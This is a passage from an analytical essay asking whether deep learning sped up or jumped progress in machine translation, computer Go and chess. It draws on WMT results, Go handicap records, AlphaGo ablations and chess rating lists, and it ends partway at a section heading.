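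This makes BLEU a bad scale for measuring the rate of progress over many years. A one-point gain from one method may not reflect the same improvement in translation quality as a one-point gain from another, and BLEU has no error rate from which to calculate log error.

### Progress before neural systems

Phrase-based translation was still improving before 2014. Graham and colleagues asked nearly a thousand online workers to rate translations from 0 to 100, separately for fluency and adequacy (how well the translation conveyed the meaning of a human one). They hid deliberately damaged translations among the others and discarded the ratings of workers who couldn't tell the difference, which left about 140,000.

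The estimated gain over five years is the newer system's lead over the 2007 winners on the 2007 texts minus its lead over the 2012 winners on the 2012 texts. By this measure, translation improved by 10.4 points in fluency and 10.3 in adequacy, or about 2 points a year. Czech into English gained more than 20 points on both measures, while English into German gained nothing in fluency and only 2.9 points in adequacy.

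These gains may be overestimated. The 2007 texts and their reference translations had been public for years, so the newer system may have been trained on some of them. That would have inflated its lead on the older texts, and therefore the estimate of progress.

### Neural and phrase-based systems on the same texts

In 2015 the University of Montreal entered neural systems in the WMT contest. *Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT’15* (Jean, Firat and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural systems were by then about as good as the best older systems on a few tasks, including English into French and German.

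Neural translation won much more clearly in a different 2015 contest, on TED talks. *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) studied 600 sentences that professional translators had corrected after a machine translated them from English into German. The neural output needed 26 percent fewer corrections than the best phrase-based output and had about half as many word-order errors. The amount of correction needed is a practical measure because translation agencies pay for translators' time. But English and German differ a lot in word order, which may have made the advantage unusually large.

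The 2016 WMT contest covered more languages. Judges from 33 research groups ranked up to five anonymous translations of a sentence at a time, producing about 569,000 pairwise comparisons. Neural systems ranked first outright in four of the twelve translation directions and tied for first in four others. Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena list the BLEU scores of the best neural and best phrase-based systems in nine directions.

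| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → German | 30.6 | 34.2 | +3.6 |
| German → English | 35.2 | 38.7 | +3.5 |
| English → Finnish | 15.3 | 18.0 | +2.7 |
| English → Czech | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| English → Russian | 24.3 | 26.0 | +1.7 |
| English → Romanian | 27.4 | 28.9 | +1.5 |
| Czech → English | 30.4 | 31.4 | +1.0 |
| Russian → English | 29.3 | 28.2 | −1.1 |
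| Romanian → English | 35.4 | 34.1 | −1.3 |

The average gain is only 1.5 points, but it understates the effect of deep learning because many of the phrase-based entries already used a neural language model. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017) compared a neural system with a purely phrase-based one. When people marked every error in news translated from English into Croatian, the neural system had 54 percent fewer errors, slightly more than one halving.

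Google compared its neural system with the phrase-based one that Google Translate was using at the time. For each of six translation directions, bilingual raters scored both systems' translations and a human translation of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. From English into Spanish, the phrase-based system averaged 4.89, the neural system 5.43 and the human translation 5.50. From Chinese into English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64.

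Google summarized this as a 60 percent reduction in errors. The figure measures how much of the ratings gap between the phrase-based system and the human translations the neural system closed, which ranged from 58 to 87 percent; no one counted errors. If the gap is measured to a perfect rating of 6 instead, the neural system closed between 25 and 49 percent of it. The sentences were fairly simple, and raters saw them without their context. Even so, the improvement is large on either measure, and it appeared in all six translation directions.

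### How much text did neural systems need?

The gain depended on how much translated text was available. For *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained neural and statistical systems on increasingly large parts of an English–Spanish collection.

| English words of training text | Phrase-based BLEU | Neural BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
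| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words of training text. It needed far more text to beat a second phrase-based system, whose language model was trained on another 2 billion words of Spanish. With the whole collection, this second system scored 30.4, slightly less than the neural one.

Above 24 million words, each doubling of the training text added about 1.4 points to the neural score and 0.9 to the phrase-based score. A change of method could speed up progress in this way. If collections of text keep growing at the same pace, the best neural score will rise faster than the best phrase-based score, even if researchers have no new ideas.

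Neural systems could also do worse than phrase-based ones on kinds of text they weren't trained on. When Koehn and Knowles trained systems on medical documents and tested them on legal ones, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based one 10.2. Some of the neural translations were fluent but unrelated to the original. For example, a neural system trained on software manuals translated the German for "Look around you" as "Switches to paused".

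These results suggest that neural translation overtook the older methods later in languages with less translated text. This fits the 2016 contest, where nobody entered a neural system for Turkish into English and the only one for English into Turkish did very badly. But Koehn and Knowles varied the amount of text for only one pair of languages, so the order in which other languages switched is an inference.

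The threshold also fell as researchers learned how to train networks on small collections. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) first trained a German–English network on 100,000 words, using settings much like those of Koehn and Knowles, and it scored 0.0. They then used a much smaller vocabulary of word pieces, switched off more of the network at random during training, and made several other changes. The score rose to 16.6, slightly above the 15.9 of a phrase-based system. With 3.2 million words, the tuned network scored 32.8 and the phrase-based system scored 26.6.

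So the amount of text that neural translation needed depended partly on know-how. A language with little text could have had its jump in 2016 if someone had known the right settings, but the jump might instead have come in 2019. An average over many languages would spread these jumps over several years and make them look like a steeper slope.

### A jump or a faster rate?

The best way to measure the rate of improvement is to compare scores on a fixed set of texts that researchers kept using. The table gives record BLEU scores on one such set, the 2014 WMT test.

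| Year | System | English → French | English → German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | best phrase-based | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| 2014 | first neural record | 37.5 | |
| 2016 | Google, eight networks combined | 41.2 | 26.3 |
| 2017 | Google, transformer | 41.8 | 28.4 |
| 2018 | Facebook and Google, transformer with extra text | 45.6 | 35.0 |

The first neural system to set a record in French beat the phrase-based record by only half a point, so scores hardly jumped when neural systems took over. The large gains came over the following four years. Someone who compared only 2014 and 2016 could easily mistake rapid improvement for a single jump.

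From 2014 to 2018, the French score rose by 2.2 points a year and the German score by 3.6. Graham and colleagues also calculated BLEU gains for 2007 to 2012, correcting for the difficulty of the texts. Those gains average 2.2 points a year for French and 1.5 for German. On these figures, the rate of improvement stayed the same for French and more than doubled for German. If the newer system's training data included the 2007 texts, the earlier rates were lower than calculated and progress sped up in both languages.

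Another series supports a speedup in English–German translation. Rico Sennrich, then at the University of Edinburgh, charted the scores of the university's English–German systems on the 2013 WMT test. The best system without a neural translation model improved from 20.3 in 2013 to 22.1 in 2016, or 0.6 points a year. The neural system scored 24.7 in 2016 and 26.0 in 2017. This looks like a jump of about 2.6 points followed by progress at about twice the old rate, although the new rate is based on a single year.

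Much of the gain in 2018 came from extra data. The team had a network translate hundreds of millions of German sentences into English, then trained on the resulting pairs. Phrase-based systems had long used German text in their language models, but neural systems gained far more from it.

Human ratings can't show whether machine translation improved faster after 2014, because nobody used the same rating method before and after the switch to neural systems. They do show that BLEU understated the gain from that switch. In Google's test, a rise of three or four BLEU points closed most of the gap in ratings between machine and human translation.

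### Language models take over the contest

General-purpose language models have since replaced specialised translation systems at the top of the WMT contest. In 2024, human judges placed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs. The organisers titled their report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". In 2025 they chose harder texts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for most of the pairs that people judged.

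These results can't be used to extend the earlier trend. Since 2016, the contest's judges have switched from ranking translations to rating each one separately, and later to marking each error. The texts have also become longer and more varied. To test whether language models brought another jump, researchers would have to give the 2016 winners and the latest models the same new texts, and have the same people judge both sets of translations.

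## Did AlphaGo break the trend in computer Go?

In 2015 AlphaGo was far stronger than any other Go program, even on a single machine. Whether it broke the trend is less clear, because Go programs had always improved in bursts. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, its strength was close to what the best program would have reached at the average pace of 1991–2012, but the win came after about three years of little visible progress. The biggest earlier burst followed a new search method in 2006 and did not involve deep learning.

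### Measuring strength in handicap stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale that ends at 9 dan. When two players differ in strength, the weaker one can place several extra stones at the start. These handicaps let people measure programs against strong players decades before any program could beat such players in an even game.

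Nick Wedd, who organised online tournaments for Go programs, collected publicised games between people and leading programs and charted them in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. He counted each amateur grade as one handicap stone and each professional grade as a third of a stone. He rated a 1-dan professional as amateur 6⅓ dan, which makes a 9-dan professional amateur 9 dan. He counted a handicap of n stones as n − ½.

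At the end of 1997, for example, two trainee professionals of about 6 dan gave the program HandTalk 11 stones and lost. An 11-stone handicap counts as 10.5 stones, and 10.5 grades below 6 dan is halfway between 5 and 6 kyu, so HandTalk was probably at least that strong. The table applies the same rules to some of the programs' best results in computer-go.info's list of games.

| Date | Program | Opponents it beat | Handicap | Level shown |
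|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | Goliath | 5-dan juniors | 17 stones | 12.5 kyu |
| November 1995 | HandTalk | juniors of about 6 dan | 13 stones | 7.5 kyu |
| November 1997 | HandTalk | trainees of about 6 dan | 11 stones | 5.5 kyu |
| August 2008 | MoGo | 8-dan professional | 9 stones | 1 kyu |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | 4-dan professional | 7 stones | 1 dan |
| August 2011 | Zen | 6-dan professional | 5 stones | 3.5 dan |
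| March 2012 | Zen | 9-dan professional | 4 stones | 5.5 dan |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | 9-dan professional | 4 stones | 5.5 dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2-dan professional | none | 6.7 dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 9-dan professional | none | 9 dan |

The level of the best Go programs rose by about 1.2 stones a year from 1991 to 1997, 0.4 a year from 1997 to August 2008, and 1.5 a year from August 2008 to March 2012. It then stayed the same for three years and rose by 3.5 stones in the following year.

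From 1991 to March 2012, Go programs improved by an average of 0.84 stones a year. Extending that rate to March 2016 gives 8.8 dan, almost exactly the level AlphaGo showed against Lee. But if the average also includes the flat years up to March 2015, the projection is only 6.2 dan, nearly three stones below AlphaGo. Each program's measured level is a minimum, because a win shows only that the program was at least that strong. The scale also can't measure further improvement once a program beats the best human players without a handicap.

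The early results are less reliable than they look in the table. Someone who played the same program many times could learn its weaknesses and improve against it by nine stones or more. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had studied HandTalk's mistakes, beat it after giving it at least 17 stones. By Wedd's rules, that puts the program below about 21 kyu, some 16 grades worse than it had looked against the trainees. Gailly was playing the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but Wedd thought Gailly's practice mattered more.

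Wedd's list also mixes several national and online ranking systems, and the hardware ranges from dual-core laptops to the 1,202 processors AlphaGo used against Fan Hui. Many of the levels are based on one to three games.

### When faster processors stopped helping

Chess programs had a reliable way to use faster hardware. They searched more moves ahead and scored the positions they reached with a hand-written formula, based largely on which pieces each side had left. This worked badly in Go because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a quick formula for working out who was winning.

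Go programmers therefore relied heavily on knowledge they wrote into their programs. The first Go program, from 1968, estimated territory by spreading each stone's influence over nearby points. Later programs such as Many Faces of Go and GNU Go combined patterns of stones with rules for judging groups and small searches of local fights. HandTalk was the most successful program of the mid-1990s. According to the University of Alberta's *Computer Go Tournament Results*, it won both main international tournaments every year from 1995 to 1997.

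The clearest evidence of a stall comes from the Ing Foundation, which sponsored a yearly tournament from 1985 to 2000 and paid for the winner to play young trainees. Programs won the prizes for games with 17, 15, 13 and 11 handicap stones. The next prize, worth 400,000 Taiwanese dollars, was for winning with nine stones. Three different programs competed for it in 1998, 1999 and 2000, and lost all nine games.

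Wedd writes that increasing processor power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, although it kept doubling every two years. His games can't show exactly how strong the best programs were in those years. Many Faces of Go beat players of about 6 dan in 2001 and 2005, but with a 15-stone handicap each time, so these wins are weaker evidence of strength than HandTalk's results in 1997. A later version of GNU Go, still using the older methods, reached 5 kyu on KGS, a popular Go server, which is about HandTalk's level in 1997.

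### Monte Carlo tree search

The new method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), evaluates a position by playing it out to the end many times. The program picks the moves in these playouts quickly and partly at random, so any one result means little, but the share of wins is a useful estimate of who is ahead. The program only has to score finished games, which is easy, so it needs no formula for evaluating unfinished positions.

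Some earlier programs had also averaged random playouts, but they played only at a weak amateur level. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, combined playouts with a growing tree of moves. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. It follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches the edge.
2. It adds a new position there.
3. It plays the game out from that position.
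4. It records the result for every move on the path.

Good moves attract more playouts, so the program looks further ahead where it matters most.

The program also has to decide when to stop trying its current favourite and check something else. In September 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for this called UCT. At each position in the tree, the program chooses the move i with the highest value of

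wᵢ/nᵢ + c·√(ln N / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, wᵢ is how many of them the player won, and N is the total number of playouts from that position. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves the program has rarely tried. A larger c makes the program explore more.

Suppose that c is 1 and the program has run 100 playouts from a position with three legal moves.

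| Move | Playouts | Wins | Share won | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

C has the worst results, but the program tries it next because ten playouts are weak evidence. If C loses, its total falls to 0.92 and the program tries it again. If it loses again, its total falls to 0.87, below both of the others, and the program tries B next. With enough playouts, the search settles on the best move.

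More processors can run more playouts at once, so faster hardware became useful again. None of this involved deep learning. Some later MCTS programs used expert games to learn which moves to try first, but they did so with simple statistical models built on hand-designed patterns.

### Fast progress, then a plateau

MCTS first succeeded on small boards, and Crazy Stone won a gold medal on the 9×9 board at the Computer Olympiad. On the full board, the turning point in Wedd's list is August 2008, when MoGo beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that Kim rated MoGo at 2 or 3 dan, higher than its rating of 1 kyu under Wedd's rules.

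Hardware alone probably doesn't explain MoGo's win. MoGo ran on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores, but the next month Crazy Stone beat a 4-dan professional with an eight-stone handicap on a machine with only eight cores. The two wins show almost the same level under Wedd's rules. MoGo then lost twice to Kim with a seven-stone handicap, once after pursuing a capture that could never work.

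In December 2010 John Tromp, a 2-dan amateur, played Many Faces of Go for a bet and beat it 4–0 in even games. Just over a year later Zen beat him 3–1 in a rematch, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

Zen's rank on KGS rose from 3 dan in 2010 to 5 dan in 2011. According to *Computer Go*, the 2011 version ran on 26 cores and played at 15 seconds a move. Zen and Crazy Stone had both reached 6 dan by the time DeepMind tested them for its AlphaGo paper, so the best rank rose by only about one dan in four years.

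Handicap games show a similar slowdown. Programs given four stones beat 9-dan professionals every year from 2012 to 2015, but Crazy Stone lost in March 2015 when it received only three. In even games, the German amateur 6-dan Franz-Josef Dickhut beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015. Programs may still have improved by up to a stone in those years, since organisers set handicaps in whole stones and most events had only one or two games.

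### The first networks

In 2014, two teams independently trained deep convolutional networks to choose Go moves, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The networks learned to predict strong players' moves and could then play without looking ahead. The best of them won only 11 percent of its games against Pachi, a free MCTS program that ranked 2 dan on KGS, though its play was impressive for a program that did no search.

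Programmers soon combined such networks with MCTS. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a February 2016 essay by Miles Brundage, describes two of these programs. Facebook's darkforest, the work of one or two people, reached a solid 5 dan on KGS after improving by two or three grades in a few months. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because of the addition of neural networks.

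Deep learning was therefore already ending the plateau outside DeepMind. But Zen19X reached 7 dan three months after AlphaGo played Fan Hui. DeepMind kept those games secret until late January.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, which kept MCTS and added two kinds of deep network. The policy network suggests moves, so the search can ignore most legal moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position without playing the game out.

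The team first trained a 13-layer policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on KGS. It correctly predicted 57 percent of the players' moves, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. A copy of the network then improved by playing against previous versions of itself. With no search, this copy won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move.

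The value network was harder to train. When trained on whole human games, it memorised who had won each one and did much worse on new games, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same result. The team solved this by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and training the value network on one position from each. A single evaluation by the value network was then nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the improved policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

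During a game, AlphaGo chose which move to explore by maximising

Q + 5·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average evaluation so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of playouts from the position. Suppose N is 100 and the search hasn't tried two of the moves. If P is 0.3 for one and 0.001 for the other, their bonuses are 15 and 0.05. AlphaGo would explore the first at once and might never try the second. Plain UCT would have to try both, because its bonus for an untried move is infinite.

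AlphaGo evaluated positions at the edge of the search tree by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. The match version used the original policy network, rather than the stronger copy, to suggest moves. The team thought this worked better because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

### Which parts made AlphaGo stronger?

DeepMind ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo and other programs, all with about five seconds a move. The table gives their Elo ratings, on a scale that DeepMind set by fixing Fan Hui's rating at 2,908. A gap of 230 points equals roughly one amateur grade.

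| Program | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| – without the value network | one machine | 2,416 |
| – without playouts | one machine | 2,177 |
| – without the policy network | one machine | 2,077 |
| – policy network alone, no search | one machine | 1,517 |
| – playouts alone, no deep networks | one machine | 1,457 |
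| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 1,298 |
| GNU Go | 1 CPU | 431 |

Without its neural networks, AlphaGo was a mediocre Monte Carlo tree search program, rated almost 500 Elo points below Crazy Stone. Adding both networks raised its rating by more than 1,400 points. The policy network made a larger difference than the value network, and the full program won at least 95 percent of its games against versions with parts removed.

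Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and was 961 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone. Crazy Stone, which uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), was about 1,500 points stronger than GNU Go, which does not. GNU Go ran on much less hardware, but MCTS and nine years of work on it had probably still improved Go programs more than the first AlphaGo did.

The Elo ratings and the handicap games give different estimates of AlphaGo's lead. On the Elo scale, Crazy Stone was 979 points below Fan Hui, or about four grades. By Wedd's rules, the best programs of 2012–2015 were only a little over one stone weaker than a 2-dan professional.

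Elo gaps between programs may overstate the real difference in strength. With a four-stone handicap, Crazy Stone's rating rose to 2,526, which implies that AlphaGo should have won about 89 percent of their handicap games, but it won 77 percent. The link between these ratings and human strength is also weak, because it rests on ten games against Fan Hui, played with longer thinking times. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five informal ones.

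### Master and Zero

DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo for two more years. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compare the later versions in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, again with five seconds a move. A TPU is a Google chip designed for neural networks.

| Version | Known for | Hardware in this test | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | beating Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
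| Lee | beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| Master | 60–0 against top professionals online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| Zero | learning without human games, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| Zero's network, no search | | | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. In each position, the search used the current network to look ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The team then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the search used no playouts.

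After three days of training and 4.9 million games, Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat Master 89–11. Better network design explains much of the gain. The team compared different designs by training them on the same games. Adding shortcuts between layers, as in Microsoft's 2015 ImageNet winner, raised the rating by over 600 points, and merging the two networks added around 600 more.

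The rating rose by about 2,000 points in two years, or 1,000 a year, compared with about 170 a year from GNU Go to Crazy Stone, counting from 2006 to 2015. So AlphaGo's first win looks like a jump followed by even faster progress, though the series is short and comes from a single company. The later ratings also depend heavily on games between closely related programs, and human games can't be used to check how many stones the difference would be worth.

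DeepMind then generalised the method to play chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaZero.

### Yudkowsky and Brundage

On 27 January 2016, when DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote on Facebook that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took this as evidence that progress in AI doesn't always follow smooth curves, and that one good idea can bring a sudden gain.

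During the Lee Sedol match, Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that one company with a big insight had leapt ahead of everyone else while borrowing little from rival programs except MCTS. He also thought that the range of human ability was narrow, so an AI system would pass through it quickly. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added that the loss partly undermined his post and that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs".

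Brundage called AlphaGo impressive but argued that people should first adjust for three other things that had changed:

- **Hardware.** The largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program. With only one GPU, AlphaGo had a rating of around 2,200, not far above Crazy Stone and Zen.
- **Data.** AlphaGo learned from a large collection of KGS games, and nobody yet knew how well it could do without them.
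- **Effort.** Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, including experts in computer Go, while most rival teams were tiny.

Brundage concluded that there are several states of the art at any time, depending on how much computing power and labour a team has. Comparing AlphaGo on a large cluster with Crazy Stone on one machine confuses two of them. He suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a similar cluster to see how much of AlphaGo's lead would remain.

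Yudkowsky and Brundage disagree less about what happened than about how to count the extra resources. Yudkowsky also thought that a company would put a lot of computing power and research effort into a promising algorithm, but he saw this as part of how sudden jumps happen. Brundage wanted to subtract the extra resources before judging the algorithm's contribution.

Silver, Huang and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win like AlphaGo's was at least a decade away, citing surveys from 2000 and 2002 and a 2014 magazine article. This is weak evidence about the trend because it describes what people expected. Someone who expected in 2002 to wait ten years would not have considered a win in 2015 early, and in 2011 one Go programmer had extrapolated the trend to a superhuman program within about four years.

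### Does the lead survive Brundage's adjustments?

AlphaGo had about four fifths of its lead over Crazy Stone without the large cluster. On a single machine it was already 961 Elo points ahead, and moving to 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs added another 250.

The single machine still had eight GPUs, while Crazy Stone used none. With one GPU, AlphaGo's lead shrinks to roughly 270 points, or a little over one grade. Brundage is right that the result depended heavily on GPUs. But they helped mainly because AlphaGo had deep networks to run on them, much as MCTS had made extra processors useful after 2006. The gain therefore can't be neatly divided between the hardware and the method.

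Brundage reports that the largest version of Facebook's Go program used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on one machine, but reached only 5 dan on KGS. It had fewer CPUs, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a deep network and plenty of GPUs weren't enough to match AlphaGo.

DeepMind's tournament results don't support Brundage's further claim that AlphaGo could beat all existing programs even without MCTS, which would have been a strong point in favour of the networks. The policy network alone was about 400 points weaker than Crazy Stone. The version that beat the other programs dropped the playouts but kept the tree search.

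AlphaGo's strength did not come mainly from the massive hardware it used during games. By 2017, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when choosing moves without any search, close to that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using 176 GPUs. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were also far stronger than the version that played Lee Sedol, with a twelfth as many TPUs.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* puts the cost, including earlier experiments, at roughly $10 million. No earlier Go program had a comparable budget. AlphaGo Zero moved much of the computation from the match to the months of training before it, but more search still helped. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes Facebook's open version of AlphaZero, reports that doubling the number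 of simulated continuations added about 200 Elo points even to the fully trained program.

The role of data is easier to judge, because Zero used no human games and overtook the Lee version after 36 hours of training. The team also trained a network of the same design on KGS games. That network predicted human moves better than Zero did, but Zero could beat it within a day of training. The human games may have helped DeepMind reach professional strength in 2015, but they weren't necessary for the method to work. Zero learned from millions of its own games instead, which again took a great deal of computing power.

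The adjustment for effort is the hardest to test, because the AlphaGo Zero paper has 17 authors and no small team built anything comparable before DeepMind did. The best evidence is how rival programs improved after DeepMind published its method. In 2015, Zen lost 3–1 to a 6-dan amateur. In 2016, running on a machine with 44 processor cores and four GPUs, it won one of three even games against the 9-dan professional Cho Chikun. By March 2017, both Zen and Fine Art, a Chinese program, could beat a 7-dan professional without a handicap.

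Zen had gained a corporate sponsor by then, so effort wasn't held constant. But several programs improved by two or three stones within about 18 months of adopting deep networks, after barely improving for three years. DeepMind's large team probably explains why the jump came in 2015 rather than a year or two later, but it doesn't explain why programs with good networks were so much stronger than those without them.

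## Where did deep learning leave the trend unchanged?

The best chess programs gained about 57 rating points a year from 1984 to 2012 and about 44 a year from 2012 to 2020, when a program with a neural network first led the longest-running rating list. Deep learning gave chess programs a sudden gain, equal to only a few years of ordinary progress. In document search, recommendation and analyzing tables, early neural methods often lost to carefully tuned older methods, although pretrained networks have since done much better in search and on tables. Integer programming kept improving almost entirely without deep learning.

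### Constantin's survey

In 2017 Sarah Constantin charted performance in several areas of AI to see how much deep learning had improved it. She found jumps in image and speech recognition but none in strategy games or text tasks. She called the effect on translation unclear. The effect on Atari games was also unclear, because nobody had scores on them from before deep learning.

Three text tasks had long enough records to graph. In question answering, where a program picks the sentence that answers a question, scores rose fairly steadily apart from a jump around 2006. The first neural networks, in 2014, scored about as well as the best systems of 2013. In paraphrase identification, the top system used matrix factorisation, an older statistical method. On analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, programs improved roughly linearly to the level of the average applicant, and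 none used deep learning.

Pretrained networks overturned all three verdicts within about three years.

| Task | Best older method | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering (mean average precision) | 0.71 (2013) | 0.94 (Amazon's TANDA, 2019) |
| Paraphrase (accuracy) | 80.4% (2013) | 89.8% (Facebook's RoBERTa, 2019) |
| SAT analogies (accuracy) | 56% (2006) | 65% (OpenAI's GPT-3, 2020) |

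Researchers trimmed the question-answering test between those two scores, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the gain is too large for the trimming to explain. Constantin was right about the first neural systems for text, but she wrote more than a year before BERT came out.

Constantin originally wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, then added a note that this impression came from using raw accuracy. When she used log error instead, she saw roughly linear improvement on ImageNet from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012.

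For games, she argued that exponential growth in data and computing power had produced exponential gains in performance, so that "you get out what you put in". This became harder to defend for Go later in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero gained far more than the usual yearly improvement while using less hardware per game. In chess, the only deep learning program she could cite was Matthew Lai's Giraffe (2015). Its rating of 2412 was typical of programs from the late 1990s, though she thought deep learning programs might improve with tuning.

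### The chess record since 1984

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played chess programs against one another at tournament speed from 1984 to 2023. The table shows the program that ranked first on its list at the end of each year.

| Period | Leader's rating | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–2012 | 1631 → 3221 | 57 |
| 2012–2019 | 3221 → 3529 | 44 |
| 2019–2020 | 3529 → 3573 | 44 |
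| 2020–2023 | 3573 → 3586 | 4 |

The first row averages over a jump in 2008, which *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* treats as an artefact of this list. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) charts the same ratings, so it isn't independent evidence of a steady trend.

The 2020 leader, Stockfish 12, was the first with a neural network, and its rating gain exactly matched the average of the previous seven years. The match is partly luck, because the association recalculated ratings as programs played more games. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), the final list, puts Stockfish 12 only 18 points above Stockfish 11. Each rating has a margin of error of 25 points or more, so the list isn't precise enough to establish whether the network helped.

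It also mixes gains from better programs with gains from faster computers. The association introduced an eight-core machine in 2017 but kept testing some programs on its older four-core one. In *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020), the leading programs that ran on both machines rated between 16 and 62 points higher on the newer one. To measure the effect of neural networks, we need tests on fixed hardware.

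### Fast progress without a network

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers develop. For *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Adam Hair played 57 of its versions against one another on identical processors, with 100 one-minute games for each pair. Stockfish gained 206 points in 2013, 104 in 2014, and 96 in both 2015 and 2016, all with a hand-written evaluation of positions.

Much of this probably came from better testing. Since about the start of 2013, volunteers have lent their computers to a system called Fishtest, which plays thousands of games to check whether each proposed change makes the program stronger. At one point in 2019, according to the Stockfish team, it had 17,466 processor cores playing 25,600 games a minute. Most accepted changes add little alone, but together they added about 500 points in four years. Games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate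 differences in strength, so these gains would look smaller against other opponents.

### AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero learned chess the way AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. According to Google DeepMind (2018), it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though that training used thousands of specialised chips. In its first match against Stockfish, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, a lead of about 100 Elo points.

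DeepMind responded to complaints about the conditions with a longer match against a newer Stockfish. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match (2018)* identifies this version as the development version of January 2018, essentially Stockfish 9. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, according to Boing Boing's *Neural-net powered AI "crushes" top chess engine* (2018). That result amounts to a lead of 52 Elo points, though many headlines called it crushing.

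That is less than two years of ordinary progress. On fixed hardware, Stockfish gained between 32 and 41 points a year from late 2016 to early 2020, depending on the length of the games. By January 2020, still without a neural network, it was 43 to 94 points stronger than version 9, so it had probably caught up with the version of AlphaZero that played that match. Nobody can check this directly, because DeepMind never released AlphaZero and the two programs ran on different kinds of chip.

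Leela Chess Zero, built on AlphaZero's method, did play in public but held the main championship title for only a few months in 2019. At the end of 2023, Leela led the Swedish rating list by four points, and its 40 games against Stockfish 16 had ended 20–20. Leela ran on a graphics card, while Stockfish used an ordinary processor.

### The network inside Stockfish

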